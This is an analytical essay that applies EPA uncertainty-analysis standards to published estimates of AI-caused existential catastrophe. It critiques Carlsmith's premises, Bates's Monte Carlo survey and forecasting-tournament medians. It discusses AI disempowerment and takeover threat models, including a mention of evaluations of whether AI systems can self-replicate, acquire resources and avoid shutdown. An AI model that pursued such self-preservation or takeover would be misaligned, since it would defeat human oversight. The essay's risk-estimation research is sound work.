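Neither number should be treated as what the public really believes. Someone who thinks extinction very unlikely may write "1 percent" because it feels like the smallest ordinary answer, and someone shown the odds of rare accidents may just pick a number of similar size. The second group saw both those examples and a different format, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gap each caused.

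The superforecasters' median probability for AI-caused extinction by 2030 was 0.0001 percent, so they were willing to enter small percentages. Bates's respondents had more trouble with the format. Bates discloses that some entered "50" and others "0.5" for the same probability, and that a final validation question was needed to catch the errors. Bates also discloses changing every answer of 0 or 100 percent to 1 or 99 percent but leaving an answer of 99.9 percent unchanged, which made it higher than the adjusted answers of 100 percent.

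EPA's task force recommends presenting results as frequencies, such as 43 in 10,000, because most people find them easier to understand than decimals. The public survey suggests that analysts should be careful about using that format to collect judgments. Randomly assigning panel members to one of the two formats would take little effort and would show whether the format affected their answers.

### What the two camps disclosed about their disagreement

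The Forecasting Research Institute's follow-up project, published in 2024, tested whether long discussion would close the gap between specialists and superforecasters, as it should if the gap came mostly from wording and misunderstanding. In what the Institute called an adversarial collaboration, 22 participants, half of them concerned about AI and half sceptical, spent eight weeks reading each other's arguments and looking for the facts that divided them.

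The institute disclosed that staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the institute, and members of the effective altruism movement had suggested the concerned participants, and that most of the sceptics were superforecasters. Readers therefore cannot tell from the project whether the disagreement came from expertise, forecasting habits or how people joined each camp.

Over the eight weeks, the concerned group's median probability of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100 fell from 25 to 20 percent, while the sceptics' median rose from 0.1 to 0.12 percent. The ratio between the two medians fell from 250 to 167. Almost all the change in percentage points came from the concerned group, though each median changed by a fifth of its starting value.

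The written reasons were more informative than the revised numbers. The two groups expected fairly similar progress in AI by 2030, so their disagreement was not mainly about the next few years. Each group placed the burden of proof on the other. The sceptics thought that the world usually changes slowly and that a claim as extreme as human disempowerment needs very strong evidence, while the concerned participants thought that building systems more capable than people was dangerous unless somebody could show otherwise.

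The organisers asked participants how they would change their estimates if various questions were answered by 2030, so readers can at least see what kind of evidence would be needed to change them. The most informative question was whether METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, or a similar body would find that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The concerned participants' estimates averaged 22.7 percentage points above the sceptics', and participants expected the answer to that question to narrow the gap by 1.2 points.

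## Which inputs and assumptions drive the answer

The follow-up's organisers asked which findings would change people's estimates. This was a rough version of the sensitivity analysis that condition 3 requires.

Guiding principles 1 and 2 set the order of work. *Guidance on application*, from PBL, the Dutch government's environmental assessment agency, restates them as running preliminary tests to find out which model structures, assumptions and parameters contribute most to the uncertainty, then restricting the probabilistic work to the significant parameters. EPA defines sensitivity analysis mainly as ranking a model's inputs by how much they contribute to the spread of its results. A broader kind changes the model itself.

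In the water example, the amount people drink varies fivefold and their weight only twofold. Intake accounts for about 83 percent of the variance (a standard measure of spread) in the logarithm of the dose, and weight accounts for the rest. A town with money for one more survey should therefore measure how much people drink.

### Carlsmith's own test

Carlsmith's sensitivity test gave about 1 percent with low-end inputs and about 40 percent with high-end ones. He says that sampling the premises' probabilities from distributions narrows this range a little but misses some of the correlations between them. His central estimate also varies between about 1 and 10 percent with his mood.

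Reaching 40 percent takes more pessimism than one might expect. Even if premises 3 and 5 were both certain, the product would be only 32 percent, so he must have raised the probabilities of other premises too. Reaching the low end seems to take a less extreme change, since a shift in mood is enough to lower his estimate to 1 percent.

A reviewer would still need the twelve low and high figures, and the result when each premise varies on its own. It would also help to know which premises change with Carlsmith's mood. If premises 3 and 5 account for all of that movement and share it equally, each would range from about 18 to 56 percent, and Carlsmith would know which two questions to think about for longer. Without this information, readers know that the estimate is unstable but not why, so condition 3 is only partly met. Carlsmith could fix this, probably by adding a single page.

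### Why a simple test cannot rank the premises

Raising any factor in a product by a tenth raises the result by a tenth, so a product is poorly suited to the common first test of raising each input by a tenth in turn to see which one changes the result most. Carlsmith's estimate goes from 5.1 to 5.7 percent whichever of the first five premises a reader raises. Premise 6 cannot rise that far, since its probability would be 104.5 percent, but lowering it by a tenth has the same effect as lowering any of the others by a tenth.

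Adding ten percentage points to each premise's probability ranks premises 3 and 5 first only because they have the lowest probabilities. Ten points is a quarter of 40 percent but an eighth of 80 percent. The test doesn't account for how sure anyone is about these probabilities.

It is more informative to make one premise certain and leave the others alone, which gives a ceiling for each:

| Premise | Published figure | Estimate if certain |
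|---|---|---|
| 1. Advanced systems are feasible | 65% | 7.9% |
| 2. Strong incentives to build them | 80% | 6.4% |
| 3. Alignment is much harder | 40% | 12.8% |
| 4. A trillion dollars of damage | 65% | 7.9% |
| 5. Permanent disempowerment | 40% | 12.8% |
| 6. Disempowerment is a catastrophe | 95% | 5.4% |

Changing the probability of a single premise can raise Carlsmith's estimate to at most 12.8 percent. Someone who accepts the six-step structure but puts the risk at 20 percent must therefore disagree with Carlsmith about at least two premises. A single premise can, however, lower the estimate to zero if the reader is sure it is false.

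Ceilings show how far a premise could raise the estimate, but not how likely it is to do so. To show that likelihood, an author has to give each premise a range, and readers can rank the premises only by the widths of those ranges.

### A worked example with invented ranges

The ranges below are illustrative, because Carlsmith published no ranges for the individual premises. Each premise takes either its low or its high value, with equal probability, and his figure is halfway between them. The two middle columns show the estimate when one premise's value changes and the other five stay at his figures.

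| Premise | Low and high | Estimate at low | Estimate at high | Share of variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45%, 85% | 3.6% | 6.7% | 8% |
| 2 | 65%, 95% | 4.2% | 6.1% | 3% |
| 3 | 15%, 65% | 1.9% | 8.3% | 41% |
| 4 | 45%, 85% | 3.6% | 6.7% | 8% |
| 5 | 15%, 65% | 1.9% | 8.3% | 41% |
| 6 | 91%, 99% | 4.9% | 5.4% | 0.1% |

The last column divides up the variance of the logarithm of the result. Logarithms turn a product into a sum, and if the premises vary independently, which they probably don't, the variance of the sum is the sum of the six variances. For an input with two equally likely values, the variance is:

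(½ × ln(high ÷ low))²

For premise 3, ln(65 ÷ 15) is 1.466. Half of that is 0.733, and squaring it gives a variance of 0.538. The six variances add up to 1.315, so premise 3 contributes 0.538 ÷ 1.315, or 41 percent. The shares are nearly the same if every value within each range is equally likely, instead of only the two ends: 40 percent each for premises 3 and 5, 8 percent each for premises 1 and 4, and 3 percent for premise 2.

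Given these ranges, under principle 2, an analyst could fix premise 6 at 95 percent instead of giving it a distribution. A simulation that varied only premises 3 and 5 would keep about 82 percent of the variance. As topics for further study, the difficulty of alignment and the world's ability to recover from a disaster would rank well above the timing of advanced systems.

But the ranking depends on the invented widths. Suppose an author is fairly confident about premises 3 and 5 and gives each a range of 30 to 50 percent, leaving the others unchanged. Premises 1 and 4 then contribute 27 percent each, and premises 3 and 5 only 18 percent each. These ranges also don't reproduce Carlsmith's test. Setting every premise low gives 0.3 percent and setting every premise high gives 29 percent, whereas he got 1 and 40 percent. Because only Carlsmith can say how unsure he was about each premise, an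 outsider can do no more than demonstrate the method.

The ranking can also change over time. AI has progressed faster since 2022 than the tournament's participants expected, so an author repeating the exercise today might put premise 1 between 80 and 100 percent. At the midpoint of that range, the estimate would rise from 5.1 to 7.1 percent, but premise 1's share of the variance would fall from 8 to 1 percent.

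### Changing the structure of the model

All these calculations assume that multiplying six probabilities is the right way to estimate the risk. EPA treats a badly specified or oversimplified model as a separate source of uncertainty, and wants readers to understand how much plausible alternative models could affect the conclusions.

Carlsmith's three-premise version, which gives 4.6 percent, merges premises 4 to 6 into a single step at 20 percent. Making that step certain would raise the estimate to 22.8 percent, whereas making premise 4, 5 or 6 certain in the six-premise version raises it to at most 12.8 percent. Which premise matters most therefore depends partly on how an author divides the argument. Carlsmith doubts that the shorter version removes much bias, because he had become used to thinking in six premises.

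Bates questioned the assumption that timing doesn't matter, and replaced the single chain of premises with a simulation of which of three outcomes happens first: out-of-control AI causes a catastrophe, researchers solve alignment completely, or some other disaster occurs. The simulation draws dates from a survey of people interested in AI risk.

The survey's median date for catastrophe was between 2054 and 2057, depending on how Bates asked, and its median date for alignment was 2060. A model that used only the medians would always put alignment a few years after catastrophe. Suppose instead, with invented dates, that catastrophe is equally likely to come in 2045, 2055 or 2065, and alignment in 2040, 2060 or 2080. The median for alignment is still five years later than the median for catastrophe, but alignment comes first in four of the nine combinations.

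In Bates's model, allowing for this reduced the estimated risk of an out-of-control AI catastrophe by about a third, from 9.8 to 6.7 percent. Bates kept the probabilities at their survey averages in both versions, so the drop comes from the change in the model's structure. Moving the date of invention from 2024 to 2070 also roughly halved the estimated risk, because it gave researchers more time.

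Some of the probability moved to nuclear war and other disasters, so the world in this model is not a third safer. The simulation may also count progress on alignment twice. When Carlsmith chose 40 percent for premise 3, he noted that 50 years is a long time in which to make such progress, and Bates's respondents may have made a similar allowance in their probabilities. Bates doesn't present the new model as better for every purpose, and points out that progress on alignment may depend on money or expertise instead of time.

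Martin, Chrisman and Englander kept the six premises but combined them with other evidence. Users of their model, built in the program Analytica, set a probability for each premise and then choose how much weight to give "outside view" arguments. These arguments compare the prediction of AI catastrophe with similar claims, such as earlier predictions of human extinction or transformative technologies.

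Suppose the outside view suggests a risk of 1 percent. If the six-premise estimate of 5.1 percent counts three times as much, a simple weighted average is 4.1 percent. Participants in a workshop on the model recommended equal weights, which give 3.1 percent. The weight is another input, and a reviewer would want to see a range for it too. The participants also suggested splitting premise 3 in two, to separate how hard aligned systems are to build from how likely someone is to build misaligned ones.

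### Starting from survival

According to *AI survival stories, types of risk, and the precautionary principle* (2025), Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne begin *AI Survival Stories* by assuming that powerful AI will destroy humanity, then ask what could save us. Most of the debate takes humanity's survival for granted and asks what could go wrong.

"AI Survival Stories" describes four ways humanity might survive. Scientific barriers might stop AI from becoming extremely powerful, or humanity might ban the research. If extremely powerful systems do arrive, their goals might keep them from destroying us, or we might reliably detect and disable the dangerous ones. Any one of these is enough, so the probability of destruction is the product of four probabilities of failure, each assuming that the earlier safeguards have failed.

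If each of the four safeguards has a 50 percent chance of working, the risk of destruction is 0.5⁴, or 6.25 percent. The risk is 0.01 percent if each has a 90 percent chance, as the optimist assumes, and 66 percent if each has a 10 percent chance, as the pessimist assumes. Cappelen and colleagues write that the optimist thinks survival is 6,561 times as likely as the pessimist does, but that figure is the ratio between their chances of destruction. Their chances of survival, 99.99 and 34 percent, differ by a factor of about three.

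Cappelen and colleagues conclude that the risk is at least 5 percent, because a lower estimate requires a lot of confidence in the safeguards. To get the risk down to 5 percent, someone who gives the first two safeguards an 80 percent chance of working between them still needs a 75 percent chance that one of the other two will work. This is useful for showing optimists what they are committed to, but 75 percent isn't obviously unreasonable. Carlsmith's premises 3 to 6 imply a 90 percent chance of avoiding catastrophe even if advanced systems are feasible and people have strong incentives to build them. But his estimate runs only to 2070, while Cappelen and colleagues consider the next few thousand years, so the two figures are not directly comparable.

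In the commentary *What are the odds?*, Grossi (2025) argues that even the 6.25 percent depends on how the estimate is structured. The best way to supervise powerful AI may be to use other AI, which works only if alignment has succeeded. If alignment has failed, half of the possible ways to supervise AI may no longer work, so the chance that this last safeguard works should fall from 50 to 25 percent. This raises the risk to 9.4 percent. (Grossi calls this an increase of roughly a third, but it is 50 percent.) Accounting for a similar overlap between supervision and a research ban raises the risk to 10.4 percent.

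The model might also leave out ways to survive that nobody has thought of. Grossi adds a fifth safeguard for these, with a 50 percent chance of working, and the risk falls to 3.1 percent. With four such safeguards instead of one, it falls to 0.39 percent. A person who always answers "50 percent" when they have no information can therefore get anywhere from 0.39 to 10.4 percent, a 27-fold range.

The upward half of this range is less convincing than the downward half. Cappelen and colleagues already define each probability as conditional on the earlier failures. Someone who has really imagined alignment failing, and still gives supervision a 50 percent chance, has no reason to lower it. Grossi's correction applies to people who forgot to take the earlier failures into account. The unknown safeguards are harder to dismiss, because an author can't work out how many there are, however careful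 they are. But EPA asks about plausible alternative models, and an author can satisfy that by trying a few of them and reporting the results.

Of these comparisons, only Bates's holds people's answers fixed while changing the model's structure. The others also change the probabilities, the endpoint or the person making the judgment. Carlsmith could test the effect of structure more cleanly by putting his own beliefs into a race model and a survival model and explaining any difference from his 5 percent estimate.

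### Do long arguments make the risk look too small?

Some critics think dividing an event into many steps leads people to underestimate its probability, which the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky calls the multiple stage fallacy. Carlsmith describes three ways this could happen. People may not fully imagine that the earlier premises have come true, and so give the later ones too low a probability. They may hesitate to give any premise a very high probability, so that each extra premise pulls the product down. And the conclusion may be true even when one of the premises is false.

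The second problem is easiest to see with someone who answers "50 percent" to everything:

| Structure | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| Catastrophe requires six things to go wrong | 1.6% |
| Catastrophe requires four things to go wrong | 6.25% |
| Catastrophe requires three things to go wrong | 12.5% |
| Survival requires six things to go right | 98.4% |

Even a much smaller reluctance would affect Carlsmith's estimate. If caution led him to set the probability of each of the first five premises at nine-tenths of its correct value, the correct product would be 8.7 percent instead of 5.1 percent.

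He replies that using fewer premises, or forecasting the conclusion directly, can hide how many things have to happen. He adds that a possible bias in one method doesn't show that another method is better, and that some events really do depend on many conditions. These are good replies, but they leave the size of the bias unknown. His three-premise version came out slightly lower than the original, though it should have come out higher if the objection were right. This is weak evidence against the objection, because he chose both sets of numbers and tried to keep them consistent.

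A reviewer of Carlsmith's report raised a related concern about framing. A reader who asks whether "an AI system" will disempower humanity may picture a single developer making a single decision. But to be safe, the world has to reach a point where no developer deploys such a system. If 20 developers each had an independent 3 percent chance of deploying one, the chance that at least one would is 46 percent. Carlsmith agreed that his report could have put more emphasis on the need to reach that point. But he thought that estimating the overall chance of a good future would bring in too many other questions, including whether people would misuse perfectly obedient AI.

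Long arguments may also make the risk look too large. The survey of AI researchers suggested that a specific route to disaster can seem more likely than it is, and Carlsmith has a background sense that such visions of the future are generally wrong, often in ways their authors never discussed. It is not clear which effect is larger. It could help to randomly assign people to the six-premise argument, the three-premise argument or a direct question about the conclusion, and compare their answers.

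### What the tournament could vary instead

Condition 3 is hard to apply to the tournament, which has no premises to raise or lower. An outsider can check how the median changes when some forecasters are left out, but this tests the organisers' choices and reveals little about which beliefs about AI produced the number. EPA's conditions also cover methods other than Monte Carlo, so the tournament isn't exempt from the broader kind of sensitivity analysis just because it has no model.

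Written reasons could help show which assumptions drive the forecasts, but only if readers could match them to individual forecasts. If each forecaster had marked which of ten common arguments they accepted, readers could compare the forecasts of people who accepted and rejected each one. If the median were 0.1 percent among those who thought AI would struggle to kill people in remote places, and 1 percent among everyone else, that argument might explain much of the disagreement. It might also explain none of it, since people who accept one sceptical argument probably accept several, and the others could account for the gap.

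Conditional questions would give better evidence, provided that the same person answers all of them. A forecaster could estimate the probability that AGI arrives by 2070, the probability of AI-caused extinction by 2100 if it does, and the same probability if it doesn't. With answers of 50, 1 and 0.1 percent, the overall probability is:

(0.50 × 1%) + (0.50 × 0.1%) = 0.55%

If this forecaster thinks the probability of AGI could reasonably be anywhere from 30 to 90 percent, the total ranges from 0.37 to 0.91 percent. If they think the risk given AGI could be anywhere from 0.2 to 5 percent, the total ranges from 0.15 to 2.55 percent. Answers to three questions were enough to show that the second input affects this forecaster's total more.

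The survey after the tournament included a version of the second question. The questions for the 2026 panel came closer, covering catastrophe under both slow and rapid progress. If someone held both of the panel's medians and assumed progress would be either slow or rapid, raising their probability of rapid progress from 25 to 75 percent would increase their estimated risk of catastrophe from 4 to 8 percent.

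The tournament's failure on condition 3 can therefore be fixed. The Forecasting Research Institute could ask its current panel all three questions about extinction and publish each member's answers together under an anonymous ID. It could also ask the original participants the same questions, but their answers would describe what they believe now and might not explain the forecasts they made in 2022.

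## Input distributions, dependence and tails

Conditions 4, 5 and 6 concern probability distributions, so a reviewer can apply them in full only to an estimate that includes distributions. Carlsmith has not published the distributions he sampled from, and the tournament collected forecasts without a simulation. Bates published a complete Monte Carlo analysis in the 2022 essay *'Dissolving' AI Risk*. The essay won a third prize in Open Philanthropy's 2023 contest for ideas that could influence its views on AI, although the judges did not endorse every argument in the winning entries (Schukraft, *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*, 2023).

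### How the simulation works

Bates's 42 respondents gave a probability for each of six steps, assuming that somebody invents AGI and that the earlier steps have happened. Five of the steps are Carlsmith's premises 2 to 6, slightly reworded. The other excludes disasters that people cause by deliberately giving AGI a catastrophic task.

| Step | Average answer |
|---|---|
| Strong incentives to build and use AGI | 97.2% |
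| Aligned systems are much harder to build | 72.8% |
| Nobody deliberately gives AGI a catastrophic task | 62.5% |
| AGI gets the chance to do a lot of damage | 85.1% |
| AGI permanently disempowers nearly everyone | 57.0% |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 87.2% |

The six averages multiply to 18.7 percent. Bates calls this the estimate without uncertainty.

To add uncertainty, Bates's spreadsheet picks one respondent's answer at random for each of the six steps, usually a different person's each time. It multiplies the six answers and repeats the process 5,000 times. About 38 percent of the results were in the lowest risk category and another 13 percent were below 3 percent, so the median was just under 3 percent. About 5 percent of the runs gave a risk of 50 percent or more. The headline estimate of about 1.6 percent is the geometric mean of odds.

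Bates took the method from a 2018 paper by Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord about why we see no alien civilizations. Sandberg, Drexler and Ord argued that earlier estimates had multiplied average values and overlooked how often at least one factor might be tiny. For example, if a coin toss decided whether the universe would contain ten billion civilizations or none, the average would be five billion, but there would be an even chance of seeing none.

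### Where the 1.6 percent comes from

Bates argues that high and low draws don't cancel out when probabilities are multiplied. Four draws of 60 percent and one of 10 percent multiply to 1.3 percent, and even a sixth draw of 100 percent doesn't change that. On this view, multiplying average answers overestimates the risk.

The point about a single run is correct, but it doesn't apply to the average of all the runs. If the inputs are independent, the mean of their product equals the product of their means. Suppose two premises each have a probability that is equally likely to be 20 or 80 percent. The four possible products are 4, 16, 16 and 64 percent. Their mean is 25 percent, the product of the two 50 percent means, even though three of the four fall below it, as Bates would predict.

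The survey's mean can also be found without a simulation, as a commenter pointed out to Bates. In reply, Bates multiplied the simple means of the six sets of answers and got 9.7 percent. The simple mean of the 5,000 runs was also about 9.7 percent.

The 18.7 percent is higher because the averages in the table are geometric means of odds too. Compared with a simple mean, this method moves an average away from 50 percent, towards 0 or 100 percent, whichever most of the answers are closer to. For answers of 90 and 99 percent, it gives 96.8 percent instead of 94.5 percent, and for answers of 1 and 10 percent, it gives 3.2 percent instead of 5.5 percent. It therefore raises the averages for the individual steps, where most answers are high, and lowers the final figure, because most of the simulated results are low.

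| Calculation | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Take the geometric mean of odds for each step, then multiply | 18.7% |
| Take the simple mean for each step, then multiply | 9.7% |
| Multiply within each run, then take the simple mean | 9.7% |
| Multiply within each run, then take the geometric mean of odds | 1.6% |

The estimate doesn't change between the second and third rows, where uncertainty is introduced. The whole fall from 18.7 to 1.6 percent comes from the choice of average. The table's last line multiplies the averages instead of averaging each person's total. Bates told a commenter that this was "a tiny bit naughty" and explained that it copied what other analysts implicitly do. EPA advises that when a point estimate and a Monte Carlo result differ greatly, somebody has usually changed the data or the method, which fits this case very well.

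Another commenter used a quick calculation to show that 1.6 percent is too low for an expected risk. In 7.6 percent of the runs, the risk was above 35 percent. Those runs contribute at least 0.076 × 35, or about 2.7 percentage points, to the expected risk, even if the risk in every other run is zero.

### What a low-risk run represents

Bates puts less weight on the 1.6 percent figure than on the claim that we probably live in a world where the risk is below 3 percent. In the comments, Bates explained this with the example of a house buyer. The buyer hears that houses in the neighbourhood have a 10 percent chance of catching fire each year. A builder then reveals that a bad electrician wired some of the houses, which have a 50 percent chance of fire, while the rest have a 1 percent chance. The buyer should find out who wired the house, because the right precautions are very different in the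 two cases.

That is a good reason to research which case we are in, but it doesn't justify a lower number in the meantime. The overall risk is 10 percent if the bad electrician wired about 18 percent of the houses. Until somebody checks the wiring, an insurer has to charge for a 10 percent risk. The geometric mean of odds across these houses is 2.3 percent, and an insurer who charged for that would collect too little to cover its claims.

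The comparison also treats each simulated run as a possible state of the world, as each house has its own wiring, when the runs are combinations of different people's opinions. One commenter imagined two respondents who both put the chance of disaster at 50 percent. One thinks the outcome is like a coin toss that nobody can influence. The other thinks alignment is equally likely to be very easy, with a 1 percent risk, or very hard, with a 99 percent risk. They would give the survey the same answer even though they disagree about what kinds of world are possible. Bates's survey asked for a single number at each step, so it can't show how probability is divided between safe and dangerous worlds.

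A given risk can also be divided in more than one way. Another commenter noted that a 10 percent risk could be an even chance of a 9.9 or 10.1 percent risk, or an even chance of a 1 or 19 percent risk. It could also be a 10 percent chance of a 99.1 percent risk and a 90 percent chance of a 0.1 percent risk. The claim "We probably live in a low-risk world" is false in the first case and true in the third. In the second, it depends on the definition of "low".

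The claim that about half of the runs are below 3 percent accurately describes the simulation. To make it a claim about the world, Bates would need to name the facts that separate low-risk from high-risk worlds and ask respondents to estimate the risk in each kind of world.

### Which average to report

Critics spent much of the discussion on the geometric mean of odds. One proposed a bet in which you toss a fair coin and then a second coin whose chance of heads is equally likely to be 2 or 98 percent. You win $80 if both land heads and lose $20 otherwise. Your chance of winning is either 1 or 49 percent, which averages to 25 percent, so you gain $5 per game on average. The geometric mean of the odds gives a chance of about 9 percent. If you used that figure, you would expect to lose $11 per game and would wrongly refuse the bet.

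Bates replied that the preference for the geometric mean of odds was weak, and that no average could replace the full distribution. In the comments on Schukraft's announcement, Zach Stein-Perlman agreed with the critics that the headline should have been the mean, 9.7 percent. Ted Sanders, another entrant in the contest, thought the method suited counting alien civilizations but made almost no sense for splitting one probability into many. He softened this criticism when he reread the essay and saw that Bates was combining survey answers.

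A simple mean is exactly right if one of several estimates is correct and you have no idea which. *Average probabilities, not log odds* gives the example of two experts who put the probability of an event at 1 and 10 percent. If each is equally likely to be right, the probability is half of 1 percent plus half of 10 percent, or 5.5 percent. But one alarmed expert can dominate the mean. If one expert in ten is certain of disaster, the mean is at least 10 percent, whatever the other nine think.

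Jaime Sevilla, who also commented on the announcement, defends the geometric mean of odds by reporting that it has performed best at predicting complex events under both of the usual scoring rules for forecasts. Those tests can only use questions that have already been answered, so they may provide little evidence about how the method performs on very small probabilities of an unprecedented disaster.

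The rule also has the theoretical advantage of giving the same result whether people combine their views before or after seeing new evidence. Suppose the experts at 1 and 10 percent learn something that multiplies the odds by four. The geometric mean of odds gives 11.8 percent in either order. The simple mean gives 18.9 percent if they average first and 17.3 percent if they update first.

The tournament's rule, the median, has the practical advantage that it stays the same if the most extreme forecaster enters 0.0001 percent instead of 0.01 percent, and the tournament's forecasts covered several orders of magnitude. But it can be very unstable when a group divides into two camps. Here are two invented groups of eleven forecasters, in which only one person changes sides:

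| | Six say 0.1%, five say 50% | Five say 0.1%, six say 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 0.1% | 50% |
| Simple mean | 22.8% | 27.3% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 2.3% | 4.2% |

No single rule is best for combining people's overall judgments, but the choice is less debatable for a simulation. If a regulator accepts the model and wants to multiply the probability by a loss, the simple mean of the runs is the correct figure, because the expected loss depends on the mean and no other average. Bates instead applied a rule for pooling people's considered opinions to 5,000 combinations of inputs that nobody had assessed.

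Condition 5 avoids much of this argument by calling for the mean, the median and other figures together. EPA also asks for two curves for every input and output, one above the other. The density curve shows how likely each value is, and the cumulative curve shows the chance that the result falls below that value.

For the output, Bates gives a bar chart of risk categories, a panel of summary statistics and a density curve. To find the share of runs below a given risk, readers have to estimate areas under the density curve on a logarithmic scale, which Bates admits is "slightly fiddly". A cumulative curve would show that share directly. For the inputs, Bates plots every answer to the question about permanent disempowerment. The other five steps have only smoothed curves, which separate the runs below 3 percent from those above 35 percent.

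EPA's appendix lets analysts fit a standard curve to their data or draw directly from the data, and says that experts disagree about which is better. Bates tried to fit standard curves, found that they matched the answers badly, and drew from the answers instead. This is reasonable, but it means no run can contain a value that no respondent gave. The input distributions also show only how much the respondents disagreed, because the survey had no place for people to say how unsure they were. Some told Bates that their real view had two separate peaks.

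Bates therefore meets condition 5's requirements for choosing distributions and some of its requirements for presenting them. It fails the rest, but adding six more pairs of graphs and a cumulative curve for the output would fix most of that. Anyone can use the tournament's released forecasts to add its missing mean and two curves.

### Dependence between the premises

Bates's simulation draws each step independently. Condition 4 requires an analyst to discuss any moderate or strong dependence between inputs, account for it, and report its effect on the result.

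The illustrative ranges from the sensitivity analysis, which give each of Carlsmith's six premises equally likely low and high values, show how large that effect can be. The estimate is 0.27 percent when all six values are low and 28.7 percent when all six are high.

If the premises vary independently, the mean is 5.1 percent, the same as Carlsmith's estimate. If they are always either all low or all high, the mean is the average of 0.27 and 28.7 percent, or 14.5 percent. The table also includes cases in which the premises move together only some of the time and otherwise vary independently.

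| How often all six move together | Mean | Chance that the risk is above 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 5.1% | 3% |
| A quarter of the time | 7.5% | 15% |
| Half of the time | 9.8% | 27% |
| Always | 14.5% | 50% |

The upper tail changes far more than the mean, which is why EPA considers dependence especially important when an assessment focuses on the high end. Dependence can also lower the mean. If a high value for one premise tended to come with a low value for another, the mean would fall below 5.1 percent.

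The geometric mean of the probabilities is 2.8 percent in every row because the logarithm of the result is a sum, and the average of a sum doesn't depend on whether its parts move together. Bates's geometric mean of odds rises only slightly, from 2.9 percent when the premises are independent to 3.2 percent when they always move together. An analyst who reports only a geometric mean could therefore miss a dependence that nearly triples the expected risk.

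### Why conditional premises don't remove it

Carlsmith's probabilities and those in Bates's survey are conditional on the earlier steps. This conditioning accounts only for dependence between events, such as the link Grossi drew between failed alignment and failed supervision.

Condition 4 concerns dependence between the probability estimates. Suppose AI systems become much more capable in a few months instead of over ten years. Developers would have less time to test them, so premise 3 would be more likely. Governments would have less time to respond to an accident, so premises 4 and 5 would also be more likely. Someone who doesn't know how fast progress will be is therefore unsure about all three conditional probabilities for the same reason. If the probability of premise 3 turns out to be higher than expected, the other two are probably higher as well, even though each is already conditional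 on the earlier premises being true.

In the example of low and high values, suppose an author thinks it equally likely that all the low values or all the high values are correct. Premise 1 has a probability of 45 percent on the low values and 85 percent on the high values, so if it comes true, the author should become 65 percent sure of the high values. If premises 1 to 4 all come true, the author should be 96 percent sure. The correct probability for premise 5 is then 63 percent, well above the 40 percent midpoint between its low and high values. Calculated this way, the probabilities of the six premises are 65, 85, 52, 82, 63 and 99 percent, which multiply to 14.5 percent.

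The 14.5 percent is not a correction to Carlsmith's estimate, because his product is right if he allowed for this kind of learning when he chose 40 percent for premise 5. But an analyst who puts a range around each of Carlsmith's figures and draws from the ranges independently assumes that we can learn nothing about one premise from another.

### How much dependence there was in the survey

A commenter on Bates's essay gave a simple example of how sampling each step independently can misrepresent people's opinions. One respondent gives each of six steps a probability of 10 percent, and another gives each step 99 percent. Their overall estimates are one in a million and 94 percent, with a mean of 47 percent. If each step's probability is instead drawn at random from either respondent, the mean is only 2.6 percent. Of the 64 possible combinations, 62 mix the two respondents' answers and represent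 a view that neither holds.

Another commenter suggested testing for this by multiplying each person's own six answers and comparing the results with the simulation. Bates did so:

| | Answers from different people | Each person's answers kept together |
|---|---|---|
| Simple mean | 9.6% | 17.3% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 1.6% | 2.3% |

Some of the difference may be due to missing answers, which the two calculations treat differently. Bates concluded that dependence might be lowering the result by about 50 percent, and that this would not invalidate it when the uncertainty spans orders of magnitude. This is fair for the geometric mean. But the simple mean nearly doubled, to above the original contest fund's 15 percent, so the same survey could have supported an essay arguing that the fund was slightly too optimistic.

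Bates also replied that a table of correlations between the answers showed more correlations than chance would produce, but that most of them involved the step about alignment. With 42 respondents, a correlation has to be about 0.3 to be significant at the usual 5 percent level, so weaker ones would not have stood out. Six steps make 15 pairs, and weak correlations across many pairs can have a large combined effect.

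The other reply was that the results changed little in a shorter version of the model, in which Bates merged some of the steps that seemed most closely related. Very low-risk runs became somewhat less common, and the geometric mean of odds hardly changed. But dependence barely affects geometric means, so the mean would have hardly changed even if the dependence had been strong.

Keeping each person's answers together may also be wrong. Some respondents may give low answers throughout because they expect slow progress in AI, which is a real reason for the steps to be correlated. Others may do so only because they are optimistic by temperament. Shuffling the answers removes both effects and keeping them together preserves both, so an analyst who can't separate the two should report the results of each method.

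Sevilla considers the assumption of independence the essay's main fault, ahead of the choice of average. He would have calculated each respondent's overall probability and then taken the geometric mean of odds. If each person's overall probability is the product of their six answers, the result is 2.3 percent. The survey also asked directly for the probability that out-of-control AGI would cause a catastrophe, and *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* reports 23.2 percent when those answers are averaged the same way instead.

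A tenfold gap between two estimates from the same people is a bigger problem than any choice of average. Part of the gap comes from the treatment of zeros, because Bates replaced direct answers of 0 percent with 1 percent, while a product of six answers can be far smaller. Some respondents were probably also inconsistent. Bates considered the answers consistent because 23.2 percent is close to 18.7 percent, but that compares the average direct answer with a product of averages, rather than each person's direct answer with the product of their own six answers.

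Bates meets the part of condition 4 that requires discussion by warning in the essay that the method is fragile if the inputs are correlated. The headline estimate fails to account for dependence, but Bates could fix this just by moving the calculation already in the comments into the results.

### Simulation error and thin data

Condition 6 asks whether the results would change with more runs. For the share of runs in the lowest risk category, the standard error is easy to calculate:

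√(0.38 × 0.62 ÷ 5,000) = 0.0069

The standard error is about 0.7 percentage points, so another 5,000 runs would probably give a share between 36 and 40 percent. The share of runs with a risk of 50 percent or more is 5 percent, with a standard error of 0.3 points. The simple mean is also very close to 9.7 percent, the product of the input means. The simulation therefore seems stable enough, although the essay reports neither repeated simulations nor the random seeds that EPA asks for, which would take a few minutes to add.

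The 1.6 percent is an approximation because Bates's computer could not take the 5,000th root needed for the geometric mean. A commenter suggested averaging the logarithms instead, which avoids the problem. The exact figure is probably close, but readers shouldn't have to assume so when a spreadsheet can calculate it.

A stable simulation can be based on very little information. Forty-two answers to each of six questions can be combined in about 5.5 billion ways. Increasing the number of runs from 5,000 to 500,000 would reduce the standard error from 0.7 to 0.07 points, but the results would still be based on the same 42 people's answers.

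The chance that a run includes at least one answer from a particular respondent is:

1 − (41 ÷ 42)⁶ = 13.5%

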